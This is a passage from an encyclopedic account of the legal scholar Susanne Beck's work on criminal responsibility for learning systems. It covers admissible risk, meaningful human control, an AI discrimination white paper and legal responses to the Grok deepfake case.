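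She considered a second established doctrine, the principle of reliance, under which people who work together may normally trust each other to act lawfully. A surgeon, for example, need not check everything the anaesthetist does. Beck finds it hardly plausible that the taxi driver could rely on the car in the same way, because the machines are still largely unknown, unpredictable and uncontrollable. That reason will weaken for any system with a long and good safety record, because such a system may become more predictable than a new colleague. Surgeons already face the question with robots. Janneke de Snaijer, whose work Hörnle summarises in *The Challenges of Human–Robot Interaction for Substantive Criminal Law*, concluded that Swiss law holds surgeons accountable for their robots to an unreasonable degree while also requiring them to use new technology.

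### The victim's side

The most serious objection to admissible risk is that it may leave victims with nobody to hold to account. If everyone met the conditions for taking the risk, an injured pedestrian receives compensation, but no one has done anything wrong.

As with the electronic person, Beck doubts that money alone is enough for the victim or for society. She argues that a criminal conviction expresses society's values more forcefully than a civil judgment or a safety regulation can. Hörnle, a criminal law scholar, writes that a conviction also confirms to the victim that another person wronged her, and that she was not simply careless or unlucky.

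Beck's answer is incomplete. She wants prosecutors to look beyond the last human involved to the programmer or the producer. She says that if criminal law withdraws, society must find another way to communicate its norms, but she does not say what that would be. She also considers whether people could be held liable for creating dangerous situations, or because of their interests and positions of power, rather than for specific acts. That would mean rebuilding criminal responsibility, so she leaves it to parliament and asks whether it can be done without damaging the rest of criminal law.

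The objection is strong where someone was careless but the evidence does not show who, and weaker where the accident was nobody's fault. In the second case, a conviction would give the pedestrian a false account of what happened. A public accident investigation can meet part of the need. After the Florida crash, the US National Transportation Safety Board found fault with the lorry driver, the Tesla driver and the design of the car's system, without putting anyone on trial.

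Hörnle cites Beck's work and agrees that a diffusion of responsibility is almost impossible to avoid, but she is more willing than Beck to do without punishment. She would rely on strict licensing of self-learning robots and on compensation that does not depend on individual negligence, and would not punish people merely for developing and selling such robots. In the same collection, Thomas Weigend proposes to hold companies criminally responsible, but only if people acting for them were at least negligent in designing, programming or controlling the robot. His proposal would help when someone at the company was clearly careless but the employee can't be identified. It would make no difference if the programmer had done everything the law could require.

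### Meaningful human control

Since 2023 Beck has increasingly asked when a human has enough control to deserve blame. The keywords of her article *Diffusion individueller rechtlicher Verantwortlichkeit beim Einsatz lernender Systeme* (2023) include attribution and meaningful human control, a term from the debate about autonomous weapons.

She and Schirin Barlag apply it to those weapons in *Humanity in War?* (2024). Under the statute of the International Criminal Court and the German code of international crimes, the last person who approved an unlawful killing is normally responsible. Pressing the button is enough for causation, and the person pressing it usually acts with intent. Neither test takes into account that an operator may have had only seconds to decide, seen only information the machine had filtered, and known that she would have to justify overruling the machine if it turned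 out to be right. Beck and Barlag therefore want courts to require that she had effective control before they attribute the decision to her.

They draw on a 2022 analysis by Jonathan Kwik to explain what such control involves. Among other things, the operator must understand the system, the target and the surroundings, and be able to predict what the weapon will do and interrupt it. They would make the requirements stricter as the danger and autonomy increase, so a weapon that can kill would need more control than a reconnaissance drone. They concede that there is no agreement yet on how much control is enough. Marta Bo, also writing in the collection that Hörnle introduces, considers programmers and concludes that existing criteria of criminal law can be used to test whether they had meaningful control.

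In their chapter for Richter and colleagues, Beck and Tiedau write that the operator must either trust the system blindly or decide for herself on a poorer reading of the data. One of their examples is German law on driverless cars, which now allows a car to have no driver on board if a person, the "technical supervisor", oversees it from elsewhere. When the car proposes an alternative manoeuvre, the supervisor must assess and clear it using the data that the car provides. That data would not include the white lorry if the car's sensors had missed it.

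## Advice to policymakers and public positions

Beck's Silbersalz Festival biography calls her an "expert for government and legislator" who campaigns for technology that puts people first. Two documented roles fit that description. In 2007 she gave the Bundestag committee a written opinion on the Stem Cell Act, and she later joined Plattform Lernende Systeme ("learning systems platform"), a national network of AI experts. The federal research ministry launched the network in 2017, and acatech, the German National Academy of Science and Engineering, runs its office in Munich. By 2019 she also belonged to the Foundation for Responsible Robotics, a Dutch non-profit, according to *Autonomous Systems and Criminal Law* (2019), the University of Hamburg's announcement of her lecture there.

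Beck is a member of Plattform Lernende Systeme's working group on IT security, privacy, law and ethics. The group's web page, *WG 3*, lists her in the law and ethics half, along with the computer scientist Katharina Zweig, the psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer and staff of Deutsche Telekom, IBM and SAP. They discuss who should be liable or criminally responsible for learning systems, how to prevent discrimination, and whether the law should let people own data. Beck has criticised technical standards for serving industry, and this group also includes company staff, but it only makes recommendations and doesn't set standards that courts rely on.

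### The white paper on discrimination

In June 2019 the law and ethics half published the white paper *Künstliche Intelligenz und Diskriminierung* ("artificial intelligence and discrimination"), with Beck as lead author. It begins with seven cases. In one, modelled on Amazon, a company trains a program to sort job applications, using the applications of people it hired over the previous ten years. Most of them were men, so the program rates women lower. In another, a program sends police patrols to areas where it predicts crime. Officers see more offences where they patrol, and their reports lead the program to send even more patrols there. In a third, the makers of a soap dispenser tested its sensors only on a white person, and it does not react to darker skin.

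The paper defines discrimination as treating like cases differently, or different cases alike, without justification. A difference in results is therefore not enough, and someone has to judge whether it is justified. Discrimination does not have to be intended. The prejudice may come from old data, the hardware or the way people use the system, and because the system keeps learning, it may be impossible to find the cause afterwards. Beck describes the same problem for accidents, but here the harm is a lost job or a longer sentence.

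In the English summary *Artificial Intelligence and Discrimination*, Beck recommends that an independent body act for citizens who might suffer discrimination, since many would find it hard to enforce their rights alone. This body would check whether a system's results and explanations are plausible. Manufacturers or operators should keep monitoring their systems after release, and correct any discrimination or pay for the damage. People affected should learn of their rights and be able to go to court cheaply, perhaps with insurance against discrimination by learning systems. The paper also warns against over-regulation.

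It expresses more doubt about removing traits such as ethnicity from the data. American software that predicts whether a defendant will reoffend did not use race as an input but still gave Black defendants worse forecasts, because facts such as address and income can stand in for race.

Developers could instead make fairness itself a goal of the training. The paper reports a 2016 result by the computer scientist Jon Kleinberg and colleagues that limits this approach. They considered three conditions for a program that gives each defendant a probability of reoffending:

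- The scores are well calibrated. Of the people in any group who score 0.1, one in ten reoffends.
- People who do reoffend have the same average score in every group.
- People who do not reoffend have the same average score in every group.

Each condition sounds reasonable, but a program cannot normally meet all of them. Suppose 40% of group A and 20% of group B reoffend. Calibration then requires an average score of 0.4 in A and 0.2 in B. Let *y* be the average score of those who reoffend and *x* the average score of those who do not, with the same values in both groups. Then 0.4*y* + 0.6*x* = 0.4 and 0.2*y* + 0.8*x* = 0.2. The only solution is *y* = 1 and *x* = 0, which means that the program predicts every case perfectly. An imperfect program can meet all three conditions only if both groups reoffend at the same rate. (The English summary mixes up the errors involved. Unequal scores among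 people who do reoffend produce false negatives, not false positives.)

Someone therefore has to decide which kind of unfairness is more acceptable, and better programming will not settle it. The paper suggests that institutions with a legitimate mandate could make this decision. Beck's idea of admissible risk also requires such an institution. The paper concedes that the independent body would struggle to keep up with fast-changing systems and that companies have an interest in keeping trade secrets. None of its proposals depends on criminal punishment, which is consistent with what Beck told parliament about stem cells.

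The working group later produced a white paper on AI in the legal system, *Künstliche Intelligenz und Recht*. In it, Rostalski and Janal regard automated judgments as a matter for the future at most. They point out that the AI Act now bans some predictions of criminality based on personality traits and classes many systems for police and courts as high-risk. These rules address some of the issues in the 2019 paper. Rostalski and Janal also want rules on who is liable when a chatbot gives wrong legal advice. For this they rely partly on the proposed AI liability directive, which the Commission has since withdrawn.

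### Two talks

In July 2018 Beck spoke to a chamber of commerce about intelligent machines and the law. She opened by citing the computer scientist Pedro Domingos, who says that people fear clever computers taking over when stupid ones already have. Her main example was an earlier version of her Zurich case, in which a radiologist relies on a program's suggestions and picks a wrong diagnosis. In the 2018 version, the program left out the right diagnosis because the data it had learned from about that diagnosis were biased and mostly wrong.

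The right diagnosis was part of the radiologist's everyday practice, and she might have thought of it without the program. This makes her harder to excuse than the radiologist in the Zurich lecture, because a court could ask why she didn't notice that a common diagnosis was missing. It also makes the program look worse, since it may have kept her from using knowledge she already had. A hospital could reduce the danger by having radiologists write down their own diagnosis before they see the program's suggestions. If the managers had not arranged this, some of the blame would shift from her to them.

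In the slides, Beck also suggested that doctors may sometimes have a duty to use such programs. A doctor could then be careless either for ignoring the program or for trusting it. Beck asked whether the human in the loop was being made a scapegoat, and concluded that applying existing legal concepts to that person would often be the wrong solution. She also listed questions that more directly concern employers and hospitals, such as whether a company can force its workers to interact with robots, and how much a doctor must tell a patient about a new program before the patient can validly consent.

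Her lecture at the University of Hamburg on 3 July 2019, part of the series "Taming the Machines", was more theoretical. She announced that she would discuss the diffusion of responsibility and "impossibility structures", technical designs that prevent people from breaking a rule, such as a car that will not start when its driver is drunk. She also planned to discuss technology meant to replace state institutions and legal systems, which might leave legal responsibility without any function.

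A car that won't start for a drunk driver is clearly better for victims than a conviction after the accident. But it cannot make exceptions. German law excuses or justifies some rule-breaking in an emergency, and a driver who has had two glasses of wine may be the only person who can take an injured child to hospital. Whoever programs the lock has decided that case in advance, without a judge. This objection is much weaker for an image generator that blocks fake nudes of real people, because hardly any emergency requires one.

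### Grok and the reach of criminal law

Around the start of 2026, users of X asked Grok, the platform's chatbot, to undress people in photographs or put them in bikinis. *Bildbasiert aber unsichtbar* (Verfassungsblog, 2026) cites estimates of about 3 million sexualised images in less than two weeks. Some of the images showed minors.

On 16 February, Beck and Nussbaum (2026) discussed the case in *KI ohne Verantwortung?* ("AI without responsibility?") on Verfassungsblog, an academic blog on constitutional law. They saw it as more than misconduct by individual users, because X controlled how the images were made and spread and how the platform was designed. They asked how far criminal law can reach a private company with this much power, and Elon Musk as its central decision-maker.

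In 2024, the Hannover faculty accepted Maximilian Nussbaum's dissertation on the criminal liability of social network providers, *Die strafrechtliche Verantwortlichkeit von Anbietern (innerhalb) sozialer Netzwerke*, and Beck recommended it for publication. According to Waßmer's (2026) review, *Maximilian Nussbaum*, the book starts from the finding that criminal law has not responded adequately to crime on platforms such as X and Telegram. Beck, Nussbaum and Pielhau (2026) wrote the foreword to a volume on sexual offences that February. Its chapters cover, among other topics, the reform of sexual assault law and "stealthing", the secret removal of a condom during sex.

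It should be easier to say who was responsible in the Grok case than in the case of the self-driving taxi, because one company had most of the control over Grok, while many people shared control over the taxi. But a prosecutor would still have to charge individuals, not the company, and prove intent, because carelessness is not enough for the offences in question.

The University of Passau's *Who bears responsibility for AI-generated child pornography?*, published in January 2026, summarises work by computer scientists and lawyers, including Brian Valerius, with whom Beck once wrote a casebook. Thomas Goger, a chief public prosecutor in Bavaria's cybercrime unit, also took part. The team regards users as the main offenders, but a provider can be guilty of aiding them if it knowingly lets them create such material and takes no suitable countermeasures. Terms of service that forbid illegal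 use do not protect the provider, and may help to prove that it knew of the risk. Using servers abroad does not protect it either, since German law covers child pornography even when everything happens in another country. X had restricted Grok's image function to paying users, but the team's leader, Steffen Herbold, doubted that this was enough.

The Passau answer is harder to apply to the many images of adult women. Aiding requires that someone else commit an offence, and lawyers dispute how far the users did. In *Expertise zur Kriminalisierung nicht einvernehmlicher sexualisierender Deepfakes*, an opinion for the victims' organisation HateAid, Schmidt (2025) found that the criminal code's provisions on intimate pictures do not cover sexualised deepfakes of adults. Other lawyers think the offences of insult and of publishing someone's picture without consent are sufficient. Those offences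 fit spreading an image better than creating one. The link between Grok and X is therefore important, because a company that both creates and publishes an image does more than supply a tool.

To convict Musk personally, a court would have to find that he knew of the offences, or at least expected and accepted them, and that he contributed to them or had a legal duty to stop them. Knowledge would be easier to prove, since *Musks Chatbot Grok verbreitet weiter sexualisierte Deepfakes* (Jaruszewski, 2026) was already reporting on 7 January that Grok was still producing the images and that Musk faced possible legal consequences. A duty to stop users' crimes is harder to establish for the head of a company. In 2020 Beck had left liability based on power to parliament. Grok is a better case for it than the taxi, because someone at X could have switched the function off.

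Lawmakers have so far concentrated on the users and the systems. In March 2026 the German justice ministry published a draft law against digital violence. The first new offence would cover making or sharing sexual deepfakes, and the second would cover sharing deceptive fakes that could seriously damage a person's reputation. Both would carry up to two years in prison. Johannes Härtlein of the Würzburg robotics law centre examined the draft in the Universität Würzburg's *Strafrechtliche Erfassung von Deepfakes*. He agreed that the law needed reform but found the wording unclear. The first offence requires the fake to start from a real photograph, so it might not cover a fake of a celebrity that a model generates entirely from its training. The draft leaves bikini pictures to the second offence, which excludes images labelled as fake. A picture that Grok posts publicly at a user's request may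 be so obviously artificial that it deceives nobody, so it might fall outside both offences.

The draft does well on one of the two conditions Beck set in 2007, since few people would deny that a woman's control over sexual images of herself deserves protection. It does less well on the other, which calls for a precise and workable rule. Härtlein also thought that a ban on merely making such images would have little more than symbolic value, and Beck had objected to symbolic offences in the Stem Cell Act. The victims' side has a strong reply. The Verfassungsblog estimate comes from an article by a woman who found dozens of fake nudes of herself online when she was 21. She felt abandoned by the justice system for two years and wants the offence to begin when the image is made. Her case also differs from the stem cell researcher's phone call because there is a victim who can report it.

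The European Union has targeted the providers. The Commission opened an investigation into X over systemic risks from Grok, according to the law firm ADVANT Beiten's newsletter, *AI Briefing February 2026* (2026). In March the Council and the European Parliament both supported an AI Act ban on systems that can generate such images. On 2 December Verseck (2026) wrote in *Verbot von KI für Nacktbilder*, a comment in the newspaper *taz*, that the EU was imposing obligations on AI systems while Germany wanted to punish offenders, which suggests that the German penalties were still only planned.

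### The declaration of October 2026

Beck's most recent public statement, a declaration written with five other professors, concerns the rule of law, democracy and academic independence rather than AI. Nearly 200 colleagues had signed it by 28 October 2026. It defends the presumption of innocence, proportionate punishment and independent courts, and calls for universities to have secure funding and protection from political pressure. The signatories accept criticism of judgments but object to attacks on the legitimacy of courts, and cite the sanctions against the International Criminal Court. beck-aktuell's *Offener Brief der Strafrechtswissenschaft* (2026) reported that the declaration follows a similar one by more than 250 private-law scholars. In the Leibniz Universität Hannover's *Zur Bedeutung der Strafrechtswissenschaft für die Demokratie*, Beck said that legal scholars should be able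 to act together when the rule of law depends on it, as she believes it does now.
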